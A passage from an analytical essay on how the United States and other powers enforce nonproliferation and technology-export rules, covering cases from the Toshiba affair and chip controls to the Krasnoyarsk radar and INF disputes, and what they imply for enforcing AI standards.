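Coe and Vaynman report that the negotiation of the NPT supports the theory, as does a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it. Coe later summarised one result as showing that, from the mid-1960s, the United States opposed nuclear weapons for every state it suspected of being interested in them or capable of building them, including allies and states that never started a programme.

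Historians have questioned the motives for the cooperation more than the cooperation itself. In the review forum, Leopoldo Nuti argued that the Soviet Union's fear of a nuclear West Germany mattered more than Coe and Vaynman allow, and that the two sides had to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. He also argued that wider strategy "clearly trumped" nonproliferation whenever the two conflicted, as it did over Pakistan. Miller disputed Coe and Vaynman's emphasis on France's bomb and credited China's 1964 test with changing American policy.

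### Whether this cooperation can survive

Russia and China helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and voted for UN sanctions on North Korea, but both have since become obstacles to such efforts. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics, 2026) describes how Russia came to rely on North Korean and Iranian weapons for its war in Ukraine and now shields both countries from pressure. China has hindered further UN sanctions on North Korea since 2018 and now imports more than twice as much Iranian oil as it did before 2020. The United States contributed to the breakdown in cooperation by leaving the Iran deal in 2018.

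Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) explain in *The End of Inhibition?* that even when the United States acts alone, its threat to cut off trade is less frightening if another great power will replace that trade. They give the example of Iran, which sold more oil to China in 2022, under American sanctions, than in 2017, when those sanctions were suspended. They add that political polarisation in the United States also weakens American pressure, because a country that gives up a weapons programme has to trust the next president as well as the current one.

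Their prediction about force has held up less well. They argued that Iran's missiles and regional allies had made American military threats less credible, but the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The bombing doesn't contradict their point about sanctions.

The United States has also lost leverage in the market for civilian reactors. Of the 33 foreign-built reactors started since 2000, American companies supplied four, and Russia and China supplied 19. When Vietnam negotiated a nuclear agreement with the United States in 2014, Washington had to accept a non-binding statement that Vietnam would not enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia would sell it reactors with fewer conditions. The market for advanced AI chips looks more like the reactor market of the 1960s, when buyers had few alternatives to American suppliers. American leverage would shrink in the same way if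 Chinese companies began exporting comparable chips in large numbers.

Petrovics thinks that cooperation is still possible because it serves all three powers. An arms race would be expensive, and Russian and Chinese carelessness about North Korea could end with nuclear weapons in Japan, South Korea or Poland. She notes correctly that many past agreements came at times of high tension. But her brief also advocates a policy, and it understates how much has changed now that Russia needs weapons from two of the countries it would have to help restrain. Shared interests may lead the three powers to set up emergency hotlines and limit their own arsenals well before they jointly put pressure on anyone else.

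### CoCom and the Toshiba affair

Pressuring allies is a different problem because the United States doesn't want to do them lasting harm. The closest precedent for AI is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western countries restricted technology sales to the communist bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its members were Japan and most NATO countries, and Australia joined near the end. It had no treaty and no penalties. Members agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, and each enforced them under its own law, often with little enthusiasm.

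In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could shape quieter propellers, which make submarines harder to track. The Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The companies told their governments that the equipment was a simpler kind that CoCom allowed.

An employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in December 1985. CoCom could only ask Japan to investigate. The Japanese trade ministry asked Toshiba Machine, which denied everything, and the ministry accepted the denial. American officials raised the matter again in 1986 with no better result.

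Governments acted only after the story became public in March 1987. Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine employees that May. On 30 June the US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba's products from the American market, and the next day the parent company's chairman and president resigned. Toshiba sold more than $2 billion of goods a year in the United States, while the milling machines had brought in about $17 million. Japan then lengthened prison terms for illegal exports and hired more inspectors, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm.

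The law Congress finally passed in 1988 was milder. For three years, it barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm and kept the US government from buying from the parent companies. By then the threat had already had most of its effect, much as one would expect from Miller's argument, given how dependent the company and the country were on the American market.

The punishment was not entirely fair. A Norwegian police inquiry found that companies in several other CoCom countries had made similar sales since the 1970s, but the 1988 law named only the Japanese and Norwegian firms. Soviet submarines were also getting quieter before the machines arrived, partly because a spy in the US Navy had told Moscow how easily the Americans could hear them.

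### Chipmaking tools and G42

The United States has used similar pressure to limit China's ability to make AI chips. In 2018 American officials began privately urging the Dutch government not to let ASML ship one of its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and they later shared intelligence on what China might do with it. The Dutch let the export licence lapse in 2019.

Restricting other chipmaking tools took longer. The United States restricted its own companies in October 2022, which would leave them at a disadvantage unless Japan and the Netherlands did the same. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, nearly a year after the American rules. Chinese companies used the delay to stock up, and ASML's sales to China more than doubled in 2023.

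The threat behind these talks was that the United States could use its foreign direct product rule to require American licences for many Dutch and Japanese machines. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. Both countries kept formal authority over their exports, which probably made it easier for them to give the United States most of what it wanted.

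The United States relied more on reward with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. American officials worried that G42's ties to Chinese companies could give China access to American technology, and in January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42. The company had already begun to replace Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under security assurances backed by the American and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to the company.

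Supplying a country with technology can create leverage over it as well as risk. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. One reason he gives is that power programmes attract the attention of foreign intelligence services and leave a country with more to lose from sanctions. An Abu Dhabi data centre that needs new American chips every few years may be in a similar position. But the comparison is limited, because a reactor needs fresh fuel and usually has inspectors, while chips that a company already owns keep working after a cut-off.

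### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, a US-led group meant to secure AI supply chains, is the nearest thing to a new CoCom. Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration with the United States in December 2025 (VOA, 2026). By the summer of 2026, the group included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean considers it the best group available for the purpose, but notes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused.

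On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories want to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications. Sensitive technology includes goods, software, knowledge and the means of producing them. According to the Tribune's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, it covers technology whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile state a significant military or intelligence advantage.

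In the declaration, as carried by Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories reaffirm the importance of "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect these things from undue access, influence or control. The word "respective" means that each government goes on enforcing its own rules, so the passage does not oblige Singapore or India to adopt American export controls. The declaration also proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience, which could eventually agree on something more precise.

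The declaration is about who gets the technology, and it isn't a safety standard either. A signatory could honour it fully while its companies skipped every safety test. Its main value for enforcement would come if customs officers and investigators in ten countries began sharing leads on smuggled chips.

Several of the countries that matter most for this did not sign. The Netherlands belonged to Pax Silica by June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), but did not sign in November. Nor did Taiwan, Malaysia or Thailand, through which smugglers have allegedly sent American servers to China.

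China objected at once. A foreign ministry spokesperson said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle". When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it had said the group was not meant to isolate any country. But a group without China cannot provide the joint pressure that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which each great power restrains its own side.

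The United States did not rely on the declaration even with its signatories. The next day, the Commerce Department issued its new chip rule, which covers exports to Singapore.

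## Objections to the legitimacy of enforcement by powerful states

Many critics of informal enforcement accept that it sometimes works, but object that powerful states have no right to do it, excuse their friends, use shared rules to win trade concessions and answer to nobody for their mistakes. These complaints matter in practice because governments are slower to help an enforcer when their voters regard its actions as bullying.

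### Rules for conduct abroad

The *Lotus* judgment barred states from enforcing their laws on foreign soil without permission, but left them wide freedom to apply those laws to events abroad. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turks died. When the French officer who had been on watch reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted him. France argued that Turkey had to show a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. The court held that Turkey could prosecute him as long as no such rule forbade it.

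Governments today generally expect a real link between the conduct and the state that punishes it, and some American claims rest on very weak ones. *Extraterritorial Application of the FCPA Under International Law* (Leibold, 2015) notes that a congressional report on the 1998 extension of American bribery law described the foreigners it covered as "physically present" in the United States. Prosecutors have still used the extension against people who were never in the country. Leibold thinks this may breach international law as well as stretch the American statute.

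Secondary sanctions penalise foreign companies for dealing with a country or firm that the United States has sanctioned. In *Secondary Sanctions*, Ruys and Ryngaert (2020) describe how these companies must choose between that trade and the American market, and they consider the legality of at least some of these measures doubtful. The obvious defence is that every state may decide who does business with its own banks and customers. This justifies a ban on entering the American market fairly well, but is a weaker justification for fining a company over a sale between two other countries.

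The separate principle of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another over matters that each state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic system. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken this principle by arming rebels in Nicaragua, but not by cutting off aid and trade. Ordinary sanctions therefore probably do not breach it. A government that has signed an agreement has also given up some of its freedom to decide the matter, at least towards the other parties. Libya, for example, had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it could not claim, as Pakistan could, that building a bomb was its own business.

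International law also allows a state injured by a breach to respond with acts that would normally be unlawful, if it first asks the violator to stop and keeps its response proportionate. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission left open whether states not directly injured by the breach could do the same. This question would matter for AI standards, because a skipped safety test may endanger everyone without yet injuring any particular country.

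### Is spying lawful?

No treaty settles whether states may spy on one another in peacetime, and scholars have disagreed about it for decades. *The Liberty to Spy* (Lubin, 2020) describes the debate after the loss of an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960. Julius Stone described a system of "reciprocally tolerated espionage", Quincy Wright called spying an illegal intervention, and Richard Falk doubted that debating its legality was useful.

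Many newer writers judge each method of spying separately. A group of experts on cyber operations concluded in 2017 that an agent who enters a country and plugs an infected USB drive into its computers violates its sovereignty, while a satellite watching from space does not. Lubin objects that this distinction favors rich states, which can afford satellites and mass interception, while poorer states rely on the cheaper kinds of spying it would outlaw.

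Lubin argues instead that states have a liberty to spy, but not a right that others must respect, so a country may send spies and the target may arrest them. Part of the argument is that international bodies have almost no intelligence of their own and depend on what their members collect. Lubin accepts spying for only two purposes, to protect national security and to promote international stability or cooperation. A state abuses the liberty if it spies for someone's personal benefit, to commit an unlawful act, to help its companies or to exploit a former colony.

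The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Why Silence Isn't (Always) Golden* disputes the related claim that long practice has created customary exceptions for espionage. Customary law forms when states act openly and claim that the act is lawful, so that other states can accept or reject the claim. Spies work in secret, and their governments rarely claim that spying is lawful. After Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013, some states publicly admitted that they spy, but too few did so to establish a rule. Lubin relies on the purpose of intelligence as well as on custom, so this objection weakens the case for a liberty to spy but does not defeat it.

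Under Lubin's test, a government may spy on a foreign AI developer to check whether it has broken an agreed limit, but may not pass the developer's training methods to a domestic competitor. Outsiders would struggle to tell which the government had done, because the same stolen files could serve both purposes.

### Exceptions for friends

Israel, South Africa and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons while on friendly terms with the United States. A review of Or Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* describes informal deals in which Washington turned a "blind eye" to the three programmes as long as nobody tested a weapon. According to the review, larger strategic and commercial interests came first. The Arms Control Association's *Israel, India, and Pakistan* argues that managing such arsenals, and no longer trying to reverse them, weakens the nonproliferation norm for everyone. In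 the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Miller's book, Jayita Sarkar asked whether there was also a North-South divide, since Chinese and Indian tests alarmed American officials in a way that British, French and Israeli weapons had not.

Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) reply in *Keeping the bombs in the basement* that the three cases were less exceptional than they look. Using declassified documents and interviews, they find that the United States tried to stop each programme. When that failed, it bargained to prevent tests, public declarations, the building of usable weapons or transfers to other countries. In 1977, for example, the Soviet Union alerted Washington to what looked like a test site in the Kalahari desert. Western governments protested and South Africa called off the test. South Africa later built six bombs in secret, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991.

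Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald, accepts that the United States did more than most scholars had thought, but suspects it would have done even more if the three countries had mattered less to it. For instance, it could have made its sale of F-4 fighter aircraft to Israel conditional on Israel signing the NPT.

India, Israel and Pakistan were not members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) when they built their weapons, so the United States did not excuse a breach of the treaty by tolerating their arsenals. This distinction is more convincing as a legal argument than as an answer to Iran, which joined the treaty and has watched a neighbour gain a nuclear arsenal by staying out.

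### Whom enforcers punish

Kaplow, in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, looked for a pattern in enforcement across about 30,000 observations. Each observation pairs a possible enforcer with a state that had nuclear weapons or a programme to build them, in a single year from 1957 to 2001. The enforcer threatened or imposed sanctions that denied strategic materials in only about 0.6% of observations, and attacked nuclear sites or considered doing so in 0.1%.

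Kaplow's theory is that enforcers judge a violator partly by the other agreements it has joined. In simplified form, one of the models for sanctions is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − 1.33S + 1.43M − 0.51V + other factors

p is the probability of sanctions, S is the share of available nuclear agreements that the target has joined, M is 1 if the target belongs to the NPT and 0 if not, and V measures how closely it votes with the enforcer at the UN. The other factors include military power, alliances and how advanced the programme is.

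The odds of facing sanctions were about a quarter as high for a state that had joined every agreement open to it as for an otherwise similar state that had joined none. NPT membership, however, multiplied the odds by about four. Among pairs of states where sanctions were a serious possibility, moving from weak to strong support for the nuclear agreements lowered the chance of sanctions by about nine percentage points.

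Both results could reflect a sensible use of limited resources. A government that has joined many agreements may be easier for diplomats to persuade and less dangerous if it does get a bomb. An NPT member that builds one also breaks a promise, which Israel and Pakistan did not do because they never joined the treaty.

States that voted with the enforcer at the UN were less likely to face sanctions, even though every state in the sample had a weapons programme or weapons. This result is harder to interpret because shared interests may be good evidence that a country is no threat, but favouritism would produce the same result.

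The histories of particular countries offer some evidence about why enforcement was selective. The United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea hard although both were its friends, and both depended on it enough for pressure to work. This suggests it was using limited means where they would be effective. But limited means cannot explain the aid to Pakistan in the 1980s, when the United States had leverage and chose to use it for the war in Afghanistan. The selectivity seems to have had less to do with hostility towards particular countries than with what the United States would have had to give up by enforcing, which is still a poor basis for a rule meant to bind everyone.

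### The arrest of Meng Wanzhou

Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief and the daughter of its founder, at Vancouver airport on 1 December 2018. American prosecutors accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's control of Skycom, a company that did business in Iran, and so exposing the bank to penalties under US sanctions. On 10 December China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat working for the International Crisis Group, and Michael Spavor, a Canadian businessman who arranged trips to North Korea. The next day President Trump told Reuters that he would "certainly intervene" in Meng's case if he thought it was necessary and it would help to get a trade deal with China.

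Canada had insisted that the case was a matter for its courts alone. Its foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, responded that extradition partners should not politicise the process. Meng's lawyers argued that Trump had made her a bargaining chip and asked the judge to stop the case as an abuse of process.

The case had a better legal basis than Trump's remark suggested. In May 2020 the judge, Heather Holmes, ruled that the alleged conduct would also be fraud in Canada, although Canada no longer had comparable sanctions on Iran. Holmes never had to rule on abuse of process, because on 24 September 2021 Meng signed a deferred prosecution agreement, in which she admitted making untrue statements to the bank, and flew home. China freed Kovrig and Spavor the same day, after more than 1,000 days in detention. A Chinese court had sentenced Spavor to 11 years for spying the month before. China denied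 that the cases were connected, but the timing makes that very hard to believe.

Mixed motives do not make a charge false, and Meng's admission supports the charge against her. But they make it riskier for other governments to help. Canada carried out a US request under their extradition treaty, two Canadians were imprisoned for it, and the US president spoke of trading away the case. A Malaysian minister deciding whether to arrest a chip smuggler for the United States might well take that into account.

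American officials have since bargained with export controls too. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Six weeks later it suspended the extension as part of a deal in which, Fortune (2025) reports, China paused its own new controls on rare-earth magnets. The reversal on Nvidia's H200 chips followed a month later. Each decision may have been reasonable as trade policy, but together they make it harder to present chip controls as a security measure that other countries have a duty to support.

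### Secret evidence and weak review

A foreign company on the US Commerce Department's Entity List has little chance of challenging its listing in court, because Congress has exempted these decisions from most ordinary judicial review. The company can ask for reconsideration, but the request goes to the same committee that makes the listings. This committee, made up of officials from several departments, can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. It publishes brief reasons and can keep the evidence secret. Other governments have good reason to distrust secret American evidence, because the American accusations against Iraq and the *Yinhe* proved wrong.

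Independent review can expose weak evidence. In January 2021 the US Defense Department put the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi on a different list, of alleged military companies, which would have barred Americans from buying its shares. Xiaomi could challenge that decision in court, and in March a judge in Washington blocked the ban, finding the evidence against the company weak. The department had relied partly on Xiaomi's investments in AI and 5G networks and on a state award to its founder. It took Xiaomi off the list in May.

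Handing such decisions to an international body would not automatically make them fairer. In October 2001 the UN Security Council froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman suspected of financing al-Qaeda, without showing him the evidence. The EU's highest court struck down the European version of the freeze in 2008 because he never had a chance to respond. The following year the Council created an ombudsperson to examine appeals from people on its al-Qaeda sanctions list.

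Countries that had no part in writing the rules have a different grievance. States without nuclear weapons at least bargained over the NPT, and won promises of civilian nuclear technology and disarmament talks in return. Malaysia and Thailand had no vote on the American chip rule of November 2026, which limits the customers that data centres on their territory can serve. Their freedom not to buy American chips is a weak answer to this grievance while no other supplier offers anything as good.

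### Laws that forbid companies to comply

The European Union adopted its blocking statute in 1996, after Congress threatened foreign companies that did business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies to obey the American laws it lists, stops European courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for their losses. The EU added the revived American sanctions on Iran to the list in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear deal.

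The statute did little to keep European companies in Iran. The French oil company Total abandoned a large gas project there that year rather than risk losing its American banks and shareholders. In 2021, after the German telephone company Telekom Deutschland had cut off an Iranian bank, the EU's highest court ruled that a company may have to prove it was not obeying American sanctions. But the court also told national judges to weigh the losses a company could suffer by defying the sanctions. The conflict over Iran has narrowed since September 2025, when UN sanctions returned and the EU restored its own.

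China has built a harsher system. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* traces it from a blacklist of foreign companies in 2020, through a 2021 law against foreign sanctions, to two decrees in April 2026. Under one of the decrees, the Ministry of Justice can declare a foreign measure improper after considering international law, the foreign state's link to the conduct and the harm to China. Nobody may then carry out the measure or help others carry it out. According to Reed Smith, a law firm, foreigners who break this rule face penalties including frozen assets, fines and bans on trade, investment and travel. The penalties can extend to other companies that a violator controls. Chinese victims can also sue for damages. Officials will support their lawsuits, according to People's Daily Online's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction*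 (2026).

China has begun to use these powers. On 2 May 2026 its commerce ministry used older rules to order Chinese companies and citizens not to comply with American sanctions on five refiners accused of dealing in Iranian oil. The justice ministry has used the new decree against the EU, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). In May it rejected a European investigation of Nuctech, which makes security scanners. In August it forbade anyone to help with an investigation of the online retailer JD.com, which was buying the German company Ceconomy.

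The second decree bans some supply-chain investigations inside China without clearly defining them. The American rule of November 2026 requires chip suppliers to find out who owns a data centre's customers, so a supplier might have to break one country's rule to obey the other's.

China also claims a right to regulate conduct abroad when it has an "appropriate connection" with China. In October 2025 it had already announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many products containing Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. The rule applied if the metals made up at least 0.1% of a product's value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. A machine worth $1 million would have needed a licence if it contained $1,000 of these metals, whereas the usual American threshold would be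 $250,000 of controlled American parts. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the Chinese rule a "global supply chain power grab", although the American foreign direct product rule can apply to products with no American parts.

Both governments then retreated. The law firm Jones Day (2025) reports that in November 2025 China suspended the rule for a year, along with a provision on affiliates similar to the American one. Global Trade Alert's *China*, a record of trade measures, shows that on 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension by only two months. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes a similar extension of the suspension of an earlier ban, which China adopted in December 2024 after new American chip controls.

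| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exporting these minerals to American military users | In force |
| April 2026 decree against foreign jurisdiction | In force and in use |

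The trade truce between the United States and China runs out on 10 January, and on 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. China can therefore bring the rare-earth rule back quickly. This matters for American enforcement because China, unlike the EU, can make compliance with American law expensive.

### What would make it more acceptable

Scholars have suggested several ways to make enforcement by powerful states more acceptable. One is to enforce a standard that others have agreed to. Brewster found that such agreement had made it much easier for the United States to prosecute bribery abroad. Carnegie and Carson want an international body to check the evidence. Ruys and Ryngaert have looked for national and international courts that could hear challenges to secondary sanctions. The complaints about Israel and Pakistan suggest that the enforcer must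 also treat friends and rivals alike.

The seizure of the *Wise Honest*, the North Korean coal ship that the United States took from Indonesia in 2019, meets most of these conditions. The standard had very wide support, because the Security Council, including China and Russia, had voted unanimously in 2017 to ban North Korean coal exports. A UN panel of experts had investigated the ship and described its voyage in a public report two months before the United States announced the seizure. North Korea denounced the seizure as robbery but did not contest it in federal court in New York, though it could have.

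The seizure is hardest to defend on grounds of equal treatment, because many other ships carried North Korean coal, often to Chinese waters, and the United States did not seize them. But it would have needed another government's help to take most of those ships, and Indonesia had already detained the ship it did seize. The seizure drew little protest from anyone except North Korea, even though its link to American law was weak.

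The American chip controls do much worse. No other country agreed to them as a common standard, no neutral body checks the accusations, and blacklisted companies cannot get a proper hearing in court. An AI agreement could supply the standard, but neutral checks on accusations would be harder to secure and keep. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had reported on the *Wise Honest*. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a monitoring team to replace it, but its reports carry less weight with countries outside that group.

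## How reliable this enforcement would be for AI standards

Doubts about the legitimacy of American enforcement also make it less reliable. For AI standards, its reliability depends largely on whether the threat of enforcement would deter firms and states from breaking the rules, because some breaches could do their damage before anyone responds.

### A condition for deterrence

A possible violator compares what it would gain from a breach with what it expects to lose. Enforcement deters the breach if

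D × A × R × C > G

D is the chance that a government detects the breach in time, A is the chance that it then acts, and R is the chance that its remedy works. C is the violator's loss from the remedy, and G is the gain from cheating. D, A and R multiply because the violator loses nothing unless all three steps succeed. The condition extends the earlier inequality for nuclear sanctions, B > qC, by splitting the probability q into D, A and R.

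The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI.

| Violator | D | A | R | D × A × R | Cost needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm trafficking in chips | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.24 | over 4 |
| Developer that skips a promised safety test | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.06 | about 17 |
| Rival great power | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.036 | about 28 |

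On these figures, a trafficker who expects to make $25 million would have to face a loss of more than $104 million to be deterred. A company with a lot to lose, such as ZTE, can face a penalty that large. But a shell company with a rented warehouse has almost nothing to seize, so only the prospect of prison can deter its owner. Sentences for chip smuggling have sometimes been short.

No plausible sanction would impose a loss on a great power 28 times as large as what it hoped to gain from a decisive lead in AI. Better surveillance alone would not change this much. Even if detection were certain, the loss needed to deter a violation would still be 17 times the hoped-for gain. Doubling either the chance that the enforcer acts or the chance that the remedy works would reduce the multiple from 28 to 14.

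The condition's simplifications mostly make enforcement look more reliable than it is. Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimates of D, A and R, which may be too low. The three are also connected, since a government that expects its remedy to fail is less likely to act and may even hide the breach, as Carnegie and Carson found with nuclear programmes. G isn't fixed either, because a state that suspects its rival of cheating has more to gain from cheating too.

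D × A × R is also the chance that enforcement succeeds against a violator who ignores the threat. If that chance is 0.24 for each of two such traffickers and their cases are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.24², or about 94%.

### When the capability arrives first

A remedy can also work and still come too late. Enforcement prevents a forbidden capability only if

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ < T

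Here t₁ is the time to detect the breach, t₂ the time to decide on a response, t₃ the time for the response to take effect, and T the time the violator needs to reach the capability.

A large data centre could exceed the proposed training caps within weeks or months, while the American chip cases all took more than a year to become public. A supply ban like the one on ZTE can work much faster, but it has little effect on a developer that already has its chips.

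This is a strong reason to act while a violator is still buying chips and putting up buildings, which adds months or years to T. The options get much worse after training ends. The United States could fly Libya's centrifuge parts out of the country and count them, but the owner of a trained model can hand over one copy of the file and keep another.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Enforcement is hardest when the violator is itself a great power, and the best evidence on such cases comes from two disputes between Washington and Moscow. The earlier one concerned the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. The treaty allowed each side to build large early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help guide interceptors.

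In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a ten-storey radar that the Soviet Union had been building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia for several years. American satellites could pick out objects a few inches across, but cloud and the long northern night had delayed the discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The radar stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory.

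The Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow of treaty violations, but by early 1985 it had taken no other action. Pentagon officials wanted the United States to respond with "offsetting violations". The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted Moscow to settle old charges before any new treaty, while the State Department wanted clearer wording in future treaties. The two countries had a joint commission for complaints, but Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, thought it was suited to ambiguities, not violations.

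The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. But Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party defence official, wrote in a note of 24 December 1986, available from George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. The government kept denying this for almost three more years.

The Soviet Union began to retreat. It stopped building the Krasnoyarsk radar in October 1987, and in July 1988 it offered to dismantle it if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. It no longer insisted that the Americans scrap their own disputed radars in Greenland and England. American officials looked for a way to make the retreat easier. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memo to Secretary of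 State George Shultz, described the most plausible solution as one in which Moscow would dismantle the radar, reuse what it could and join in a statement on the treaty. But Washington refused to conclude a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the radar was gone, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports.

In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that Moscow would dismantle the whole station. On 23 October he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated" the treaty, and implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989)).

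The United States got everything it had asked for, and the radar never went into operation. But this took six years, and it depended on Soviet leaders wanting to preserve the ABM Treaty and reach another arms treaty. The unfinished radar also did no harm during the dispute. An AI developer could complete many training runs in six years.

### The 9M729 missile

The second dispute, over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, ended badly. In the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and together they destroyed more than 2,600. Russia, which inherited the Soviet obligations, probably began developing a new banned missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a statement by the head of American intelligence in late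 2018, explains how Russia disguised the tests.

The INF Treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher to a range beyond 500 kilometres if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

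American agencies had noticed suspicious activity by 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. American officials first raised it with Russia in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014, without describing the missile or the evidence. Russia denied the accusation and asked for more details, which Coats saw as an attempt to find out how the United States had detected the violation. The request raised the disclosure dilemma again. Over the next few years, American officials gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. Russia did not admit that the missile existed until the United States published the missile's designation in late 2017, and then said it could not fly 500 kilometres.

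The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the dispute. By then Russia had evidently deployed the missile, the 9M729. The Trump administration announced economic measures against those who made it and began research on an American equivalent. In January 2019 Russia reportedly offered to show that the 9M729 could not reach the forbidden range if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The United States rejected the offer, demanded that Russia destroy the missile, and left the treaty that August.

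Their withdrawal freed Russia as well. For some years Russia said it was observing a moratorium on deploying such missiles. It ended the moratorium in August 2025, blaming American deployments in Europe and Asia (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* notes that Russia has been adding intermediate-range weapons besides the 9M729. Ukraine says Russia has fired the 9M729 at it 23 times, according to the Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Says Russia Fired Treaty-Breaking Missile 23 Times*. If so, the attacks would contradict Russia's stated range for the missile.

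American intelligence detected the violations in both disputes, though rather late. The disputes differed in how much Moscow valued the agreement. In 1988 it offered to give up a radar to keep the ABM Treaty. Thirty years later, Coats judged that Russia wanted to be free of the INF Treaty and had broken it quietly so that the United States would stay bound. Moscow had earlier used the Biological Weapons Convention in much the same way, as cover for Biopreparat.

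Against a great power, then, the most useful part of C is probably the loss of the agreement and of the other side's restraint, which fits Coe and Vaynman's theory of superpower cooperation. Sanctions add something, but they didn't save the INF Treaty. The enforcer's final threat is to walk out, and that won't deter a state that no longer wants the rule.

### What the United States and China have agreed

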